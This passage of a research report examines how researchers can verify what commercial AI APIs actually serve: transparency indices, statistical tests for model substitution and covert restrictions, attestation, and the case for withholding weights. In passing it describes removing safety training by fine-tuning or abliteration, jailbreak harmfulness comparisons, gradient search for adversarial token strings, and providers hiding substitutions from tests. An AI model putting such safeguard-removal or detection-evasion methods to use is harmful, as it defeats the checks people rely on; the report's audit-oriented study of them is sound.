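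Two further gaps matter to researchers. The examples of components don't include numerical precision, which the paper classes as part of the model, so a provider that moved from 16-bit to 4-bit weights might have to announce it only if the effect passed one of the thresholds. More seriously, all three triggers respond to changes, so a covert limit already in place on release day would set off none of them.

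### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that companies adapt for many uses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers of such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and consequences.

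The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports about themselves. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled the reports from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

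The index's final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

The average fell by 17 points from 58 in 2024, but much of that drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The published score changes for the nine companies in both editions imply that their average fell by only five or six points. The four companies added in 2025 averaged 21.5. The indicators also changed. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter.

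Still, some of the decline is real. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents late. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

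Companies did better on several of the indicators about serving. One group of four covers the behaviour a developer permits, the style of answer it wants, the default system prompt, and whether users can see intermediate tokens (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Companies averaged 67% on this group, compared with 15% on the properties of their training data. Anthropic, IBM and AI21 met all four indicators, OpenAI met three and Mistral met none.

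Companies averaged 75% on mitigations (measures that reduce harm) for finished products, such as defences against adversarial attacks and guidance on responsible use, but 37% on mitigations added when the model itself was trained. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well these worked, and none gave outsiders the means to reproduce it.

A company can earn a point on one of these indicators without giving researchers what they need. It earns the system prompt point by disclosing the prompt for just one product. Anthropic has published the prompts for its web and mobile apps since August 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which counts three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. That helps researchers who tested those apps, though they have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Points can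 also go out of date. Anthropic earned the intermediate-token point with Claude 4, but researchers using its current API see at most a summary of the reasoning.

The scoring is all or nothing, which can make a company look more secretive than it is. Anthropic disclosed what kinds of input and output Claude 4 handles but not its size or architecture, so it got no point for basic properties. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company argues that the scorers should either give it the point or split the indicator. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI described a programme that offers researchers up to $1,000 of free API use, but got no point because it didn't explain how it chooses recipients.

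Under the same rules, a company earns a point for stating that it gives researchers no free API use, but it earns the point for open weights only by releasing them. A total score therefore mixes how much access a company gives with how clearly it describes that access.

### How the two studies compare

| | Abraham and Bucknall | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 providers and 7 hosts | 13 developers |
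| Main subject | Changes after release, and the link between tests and served models | How companies build, release and monitor models |
| Scale for developers | 29 questions, up to 37 points | 100 indicators, one point each |
| Scoring | One rater, with an audit by a co-author | Two raters for every indicator |
| Evidence | Public documents and ordinary API access | Companies' own reports, or public documents |

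Eight companies appear in both studies, but they rank quite differently in each. AI21 has the highest index score of the eight, at 66, but comes seventh on the scorecard, with 34% of the available points. OpenAI comes first on the scorecard and fourth in the index. Some difference is expected because the scores date from different years and mostly cover different models. Still, AI21's results show that a company can reveal a lot about how it gathered its training data and little about what it serves. The scorecard is more useful for researchers who want to know whether they can rely on a model name, and the index for those studying copyright or energy use.

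Neither study has a question about whether the provider marks the individual answers that a filter or a substitute model affected. Such marking can matter more to a researcher than any changelog. The provider that secretly diverted 140 of the doctoral student's questions could have published its system prompt, kept a careful list of versions and scored well in both studies.

### What a low score shows

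Both studies measure what companies publish, so a low score isn't evidence that a company tests carelessly or secretly alters its models. Abraham and Bucknall make this point about their own scorecard. Meta's low total may partly reflect restricted access, since its hosted API had a waiting list during parts of the study and the rater could not inspect some features directly.

The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score on the index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or a changelog, the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points. Companies that write their own reports may be more open to begin with, but they can also supply information that an outsider wouldn't find.

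A low score is still a problem for researchers. A provider may keep perfect internal records of every snapshot and filter, but a researcher can't cite records she hasn't seen, and her readers can't use them to interpret her results. A high score doesn't guarantee that the provider's statements are true, because the raters often had no way to check them.

Some companies disclose more than others about how they serve models, which suggests that much of what goes undisclosed is withheld by choice. IBM met all eight of the index's indicators on release, including one on the numerical precision of the models it serves. Together AI also publishes precision. Companies have reasons to withhold other information. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and its examples include the energy, cost and architecture of its model. But a competitor would probably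 gain little from knowing which dated snapshot a provider used in a safety test.

Providers may have changed their practices since Abraham and Bucknall consulted their pages in May 2026. OpenAI's September announcement of its image-encoding fix is the kind of notice that would earn credit on the scorecard, although one announcement doesn't establish a new policy. The labels in Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 make the card's results easier to match to a product, but outsiders still can't verify the match.

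## Can a researcher detect a change that was not announced?

A researcher who doubts a provider's description can test the served model herself. Such tests are good at detecting changes that affect a whole model, and some cost very little. They are much worse at detecting a restriction that affects few requests, and they rarely show why a model's behaviour changed.

### The 2023 dispute about GPT-4

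In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked the models to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 followed the instruction to reason in March, when its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped the reasoning, and its answers averaged four characters. It said about 99% of the numbers were not prime, which was correct for only about half of them.

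Many users took the study as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, perhaps to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour isn't a loss of ability. Fine-tuning, which companies do regularly, can stop a model from showing an ability it still has, though a different prompt might bring it out. They also pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite".

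The figures above come from a revised version of the study that includes composite numbers, and the March snapshot still did far better. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March snapshot could recognize those as composite. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

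Whether a model's behaviour or its ability has changed matters less to a researcher repeating an experiment, because either change can alter the results. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and warn that drift makes it hard to do reproducible research or build reliable products on these APIs.

OpenAI openly offered both snapshots in the 2023 study under dated names, so the study didn't uncover a hidden change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case closer to an unannounced change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, so OpenAI may have pointed it to a new snapshot. The same paper notes that Chen and colleagues also measured how often a single version's answers differed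 when it was asked again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. Any test for change needs a baseline like this, because a model's answers vary even when nobody has altered it.

### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) offers a test with a known rate of false alarms. The researcher picks prompts, such as 25 unfinished Wikipedia paragraphs, and has the API continue each one about ten times. She then collects the same number of answers from a reference copy she trusts, such as the published weights running on her own computer with the same settings.

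Next she measures how alike the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the reference *P* and the API *Q* is

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two reference answers, *q* and *q*′ are two API answers, and E means the average over all such pairs. If the API serves the same model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the terms cancel except for random variation. Suppose two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two API answers share 14, and a mixed pair shares 9. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8.

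To find out how often chance alone would produce an MMD of 8 or more, she pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 8 or more, she concludes that the API and the reference differ. With this threshold, an API serving exactly the right model will fail about one test in twenty.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues tried their test on open-weight models that they had quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a host recognise its own text later). With 250 answers from each of the two versions being compared, the median power was 77.4%. The test always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected only about three-quarters of the swaps between some pairs of Meta's Llama models.

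In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model at a particular host. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. These audits used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1% and accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit precision as faithful. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

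The eleven failures don't show that eleven endpoints were dishonest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that hosts running the same weights on different software can produce quite different answers. A pass isn't proof of faithful service either. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, and it passed every test, so either the endpoints in the audit weren't quantized or the test missed it. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper declares.)

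### When there is no reference copy

A researcher can't run a closed model's weights on her own computer, so Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same API as the reference. That shows whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was what the provider claimed to begin with. If the provider has weakened some answers since the day of release, the earlier and later samples will match. The researcher also has to collect the first sample before she has any reason to be suspicious, which in practice means monitoring all the time.

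Monitoring has to be cheap to be practical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one endpoint every hour for a year, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, would cost $146 with Gao's method and 14 cents with the paper's own. The cheaper method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary even when the model has not changed, because providers process requests in batches and on different machines, so the method compares each token's average over one period with its average over the next. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

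Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models, so rates by provider give a fairer comparison. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, and the other seven providers had about 1.1. OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that the models behind its names did not change, although the method flagged only large shifts and examined only one token.

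The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Small changes to an interface can also interfere with it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so one-token requests stopped working there.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes without access to token probabilities. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature close to zero, even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to about 51%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes from 50% to about 99%, which a few samples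 will reveal.

Border inputs are easy to find. The researcher sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial endpoints this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. She samples the border inputs again whenever she wants to check for a change. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses text alone.

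Neither of these cheap methods would work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't let customers see the model's token probabilities or set its temperature. Both methods can also miss hidden restrictions, because they send short, arbitrary prompts such as "x". These prompts reveal changes to the weights or the machines, but a filter that reacts only to questions about virology, for example, would not change the responses to them.

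### Providers that mix or hide their substitutions

Most of these tests assume that a provider treats every request alike. Cai and colleagues examined what happens when a provider tries to avoid detection. It could recognise the questions of a well-known benchmark and send only those to the real model, or it could use the cheaper model for a random share of requests. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized model, the MMD test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time. This is no better than guessing, because the test also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

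Quantization is hard to detect even without mixing. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of quantized models from those of the originals, and the classifiers were right about half the time. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. Models can usually correctly state their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a hidden system prompt can make them give another name.

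Newer tests do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any normal setting. Using only text, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. On 26 endpoints with no substitution, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Those endpoints served two open-weight models, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a closed one.

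### Unofficial resellers

Some researchers use "shadow APIs" instead of the official service. These resell access to leading models without documenting where the answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services and found them in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. Many of these papers' authors work in places such as China, where OpenAI and other companies don't offer direct access. Zhang and colleagues worry that a paper may credit its results to a model that never produced them, though they don't treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself.

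One study tested eight models at each of three resellers. Closed models are easier to check at a reseller, because researchers can compare the reseller's version with the official API. The main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a set of prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the program missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

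The eleven cases are not equally serious. Four matched a model from another developer. For example, one sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The other seven matched a model related to the advertised one. One of these seemed to be GPT-5 sold as the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which makes little commercial sense, so the program may have misidentified it.

An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint test but give misleading results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API but about 37% through three resellers, all of which passed the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had the right model but cut back its reasoning to save money. When tested with one technique for getting round a model's refusals, the official version had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67, so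 a safety researcher who used a reseller would have reported the model as less risky than it was.

Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to use official access where they can. They advise others to record the service's address, the claimed model version and the date, check the model's identity before and during the study, and publish the raw answers. Most of these steps are also good practice with an official API, since they give later researchers a sample to compare with their own.

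### A restriction that affects few requests

A restriction on a narrow topic is harder to find than a substituted model. Suppose a covert restriction affects 0.03% of a provider's traffic, the share at issue in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. A researcher sends 1,000 test prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. Each has a 99.97% chance of avoiding the restriction, so the chance that all of them avoid it is

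0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

She therefore has about a 74% chance of receiving no affected answers. She would need about 10,000 prompts for a 95% chance of receiving at least one, and she probably wouldn't recognise it, because one unlabelled weak answer among 10,000 looks like an ordinary mistake. Comparing whole samples doesn't help, because the 10% substitution that *API-TAIL* can usually detect is more than 300 times as common as this one.

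She is far more likely to detect the restriction if she suspects a particular topic. Suppose the restriction affects one in ten prompts about training AI models. If she sends 100 prompts on that subject, her chance of missing the restriction is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

A researcher who receives affected answers still has to notice that they are worse. Suppose the model normally solves 80% of her tasks, and an unannounced restriction lowers its success rate to 60% on the tasks it affects. If the restriction affects every task, she needs about 80 tasks in each of two samples, one with the restriction and one without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. If it affects one task in ten, overall success falls only from 80% to 78%, and she needs about 6,500 tasks in each sample.

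She also needs a sample of the model's unrestricted work, and if the restriction began on release day, she can't get one from the public API. She could compare the model's work on AI research with its work on other programming of similar difficulty, or with an older model's work on the same tasks. A poor result in either comparison would suggest a restriction, but the new model might simply be bad at AI research. The clearest comparison would be with the same weights without the restriction, which only the provider can arrange.

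### A difference does not reveal its cause

Even a test that clearly detects a change doesn't show what changed. The provider may have installed a new snapshot, tightened a filter, rounded the weights, edited the system prompt or moved the model to different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues state that their method, which tracks token probabilities, can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in scores as evidence that two services differ, and claim evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model.

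Some changes are accidents that the provider has missed. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. An outsider who noticed the decline might easily have accused Anthropic of secretly switching to a cheaper model.

A researcher can narrow down the cause of a change. If the response to the prompt "x" shifts, the cause is probably the weights, the system prompt or the machines, and not a filter for one topic. If the answers get worse only on one topic, a filter is more likely, though fine-tuning could have the same effect. To learn more, she has to ask the provider, who may not tell her. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that, of four companies asked about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda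 and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

### Proofs the provider could supply

Providers could make much of this work unnecessary, most simply by publishing a content hash, the short code that Replicate computes from a deployment's files with a public formula. If a researcher sees the same hash in March and June, the provider is claiming that the files are identical. She still has to trust that the provider is running those files, because a dishonest one could display an old hash beside a new model.

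Even without proof of what is running, a published hash commits the provider to a claim that somebody can verify later. If a company published the hash of the weights it used in a safety test, an auditor with access to its servers could check whether the public was getting the same weights. Separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the filters would also show which part had changed.

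Hashes take almost no computation to produce and don't reveal the weights, but they show how often a provider updates its system, which it may prefer to keep quiet. Someone could also guess the text of a short system prompt and check the guess against the published hash, but the provider can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the text before hashing it.

Hardware attestation comes closer to proving what is running. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner can't secretly alter. The chip measures the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A researcher can check the signature and compare the measurement with a published hash. She then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, but not the provider's claim about which model is running.

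Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected system produced about 3% less text per second, and the first token took 79 milliseconds to arrive instead of 68. With one request at a time, it produced about 15% less text per second. Leading models are much larger and run on many chips, so these figures may not apply to them. Providers would also need suitable hardware and extra engineering work.

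Attestation keeps the weights secret, but it may require a company to be more open about its software. A signed measurement shows that a particular program is running, but not what the program does. Cai and colleagues conclude that the serving software would have to be open source for outsiders to trust the result. A company that won't publish its software could let an independent auditor inspect it in private and confirm the software's measurement.

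Attestation also covers only what is inside the protected area. If the filters and the router run elsewhere, a provider could attest to the right model and still send some requests to another one. Attestation wouldn't expose a covert restriction inside the protected area either. The chip would correctly certify that the program, including the restriction, was unchanged, and a researcher would learn of the restriction only if someone had read the code.

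A third kind of proof, the zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of special chips. It lets a provider show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything about the weights. That would suit a closed model well, but it is far too slow for everyday use. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system needs several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

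An auditor can check for a change with fewer requests if the provider shares the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes these checks from tests that only compare distributions of answers. With both the seed and the model's weights, the auditor can rerun a single request and see whether she gets nearly the same answer. This works well for open-weight models, but the provider of a closed model would have to let an auditor run the weights, most likely on the provider's premises.

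## When is withholding a model's weights justified?

A researcher who has her own copy of a model's weights knows what she is running, so she doesn't need proof from the provider. But the developers of most leading models withhold the weights. There are four main arguments for doing so, and different evidence would support each.

### The case for withholding

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has released them. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), when something goes wrong, the developer of a hosted model can detect misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once other people have copies. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, it prioritized wide coverage over precision in the classifiers and promised to refine them later, a promise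 it could make only because it hosts the model.

Permanence is harmful only because it makes mistakes harder to correct. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability six months after launch, it can withdraw a hosted model, but a downloadable model stays dangerous for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The best evidence for this argument would be a record of dangerous abilities that developers found only after release.

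Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. The download doesn't include separate classifiers, and users can train away the model's learned refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Another technique, abliteration, finds the internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

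Some open-weight models will work on exploits without anyone first editing their weights to remove refusals. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during 10 longer tasks that involved building working exploits.

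To support this second argument, a developer would have to show that the dangerous ability remains when someone removes the safeguards, and that the safeguards on its hosted model are much harder to bypass. Anthropic reports that bypassing Fable 5's cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. If users could easily bypass a hosted model's safeguards, withholding its weights would achieve much less.

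The third argument is that hostile states and criminals would be among those who download the model. The most direct evidence comes from "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In one of Anthropic's trials, seven chemists with doctorates worked with Claude Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant help, but ten people are a small sample. The trial also did not compare Mythos 5 with the best open-weight model, which is the comparison that matters most for a decision about release.

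Withholding a model's weights keeps them from hostile users only if nobody steals them. In section 2.1.2.2 of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state actor that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic says it is still developing its protections, but it doesn't believe that such actors are prioritising these attempts or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

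This admission is credible because it doesn't flatter Anthropic, but the company gives no number, so outsiders can't tell whether "significant" means 10% or 60%. Withholding the weights will probably keep them from a criminal gang, but a determined state has more resources and may get them anyway.

The last argument is commercial. A developer recovers the cost of training by charging for access, and if it releases the weights, other hosts can sell the same model without paying to train it. Open-weight models already compete on price. UK AISI found that cyber tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual recurring revenue past $65 billion.

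But investors will fund a company that gives its weights away. According to CAISI, Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, though it had doubled every year since 2022. Better evidence would come from a developer that published its hosting revenue before and after releasing a model's weights.

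### The case for release

Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal workings as well as its output, and they don't need the developer's permission. To test Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

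Z.ai, a Chinese company, had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI, an American government body, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. CAISI could dispute Z.ai's claim without relying on the company for access. To measure the full abilities of closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get.

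Releasing a model's weights is risky because it can't be undone, but that permanence also helps researchers replicate results. Google could retire the model that graded the DRACO benchmark, and researchers could then no longer repeat the grading with it. If they had a downloaded copy, they could keep using it.

The broadest argument for releasing weights is that if a few companies control all the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for which research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week,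 as a ransomware gang can.

Releasing a model's weights spreads the ability to use a model more than the ability to make one. Thousands of organisations can keep and use GLM-5.2, but they still depend on Z.ai, or another company with enough money and computing power, to train and release the next model.

### What would a release add?

Either side can exaggerate its case by ignoring what people can already get. The marginal-risk test corrects for this by comparing the harm people could do with the released weights to the harm they could do without them.

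Consider one group of attackers. Let *d* be the harm they would do with the model, *b* the harm they would do with the best tool already available, and *w* the chance that they would get hold of the model even if the developer withheld it. Without a release, the expected harm is *wd* + (1 − *w*)*b*. With a release it is *d*. The difference is

(1 − *w*)(*d* − *b*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group would do 100 units of harm with the weights (*d*) and 60 without them (*b*). If the group is criminals with a 1% chance of stealing the weights, release adds 39.6 units of expected harm. If it is a state with a 30% chance, release adds 28. If an existing open model is just as useful to either group, *d* equals *b* and release adds no harm. A full calculation would also subtract the harm that defenders could prevent with the same weights.

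The value of *b* depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher.

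For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 (150.0) but behind Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), a closed model released five months earlier. Kimi hadn't caught up with Gemini 3 Pro on the stricter test, but it might have on the looser one, because both scores are uncertain by several points.

The true lag may be longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve them badly.

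UK AISI measured only cyber ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. UK AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The institute puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders that a real network might have. A newer estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in cyber ability.

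A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, which it tested with their separate filters disabled:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
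| CTF Archive Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 are about equal on science questions. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on building exploits, so releasing Mythos Preview's weights in July 2026 would have given attackers something they couldn't download elsewhere. Releasing Opus 4.5's weights would probably have added little to cyber risk, because GLM-5.2 at least matched it on both kinds of UK AISI test. The security case for withholding weights therefore has to be made for a particular model, field and date.

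That case also weakens with time. If open models trail by 4 to 7 months, withholding a leading model gives defenders about that long to prepare. The delay is still useful. Epoch reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Software companies that expect such a tool in six months can use the time to get fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

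Neither UK AISI nor CAISI gives a comparable lag for biology, the field in which Anthropic raised the danger of theft. UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more often than American models do, but the test measured how often and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were right. A developer that withholds a model because of biological risk may be right to do so, but outsiders can't estimate *d* − *b* from these results.

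The marginal-risk test can miss risk that accumulates over several releases. Suppose four developers in turn each release a model two index points better than the best open model at the time. Each can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have raised the level by eight points, about the whole gap Epoch measured. Developers can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, such as a level of help with weapons that would rule out release no matter what else is available.

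### What researchers lose without the weights

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only query the model may find an input that causes a failure, but she can't prove that no such input exists, because there are far too many to try.

White-box access makes the search more efficient. An auditor might want to find a string of 20 tokens that makes a model answer a forbidden question. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one token in the string. With black-box access, she has to test changes by querying the model, but with the weights she can calculate gradients, which estimate in a single pass how much every possible change would help, and then test only the few hundred most promising.

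An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's internal activity, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. She can fine-tune the model to see whether a harmful ability returns, or train a probe, a small classifier meant to predict a fact from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests could only show that a set of answers looked unbiased. If no probe could predict from the activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, she would have stronger evidence that the model wasn't adjusting its answers.

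The paper surveys earlier work and concedes that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Auditors can also develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, a method that produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and leaves open which audits need more. The two papers are compatible because different audits need different access. An auditor can measure how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice by asking it many questions, but needs to examine a model's internals for assurance that it has no hidden trigger.

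Bucknall and Trager studied what kinds of model access researchers use. They sort access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and "meta" access, which includes training data and related models of different sizes. They classified 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining how models work inside) relied only on an API. All used either the organisation's own models or open ones, except for two interpretability papers that combined several kinds of access. By contrast, 5 of the 15 papers on evaluation used only an API.

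The use of internal models also varied with where the researchers worked. Company researchers used only internal models in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics did so in one of their 18. The sample favours companies because Bucknall and Trager began with the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them.

They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. One worked on how models keep track of letters that stand for words. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the large open models of the time could not do it reliably, so there was little point in studying the mechanism in them.

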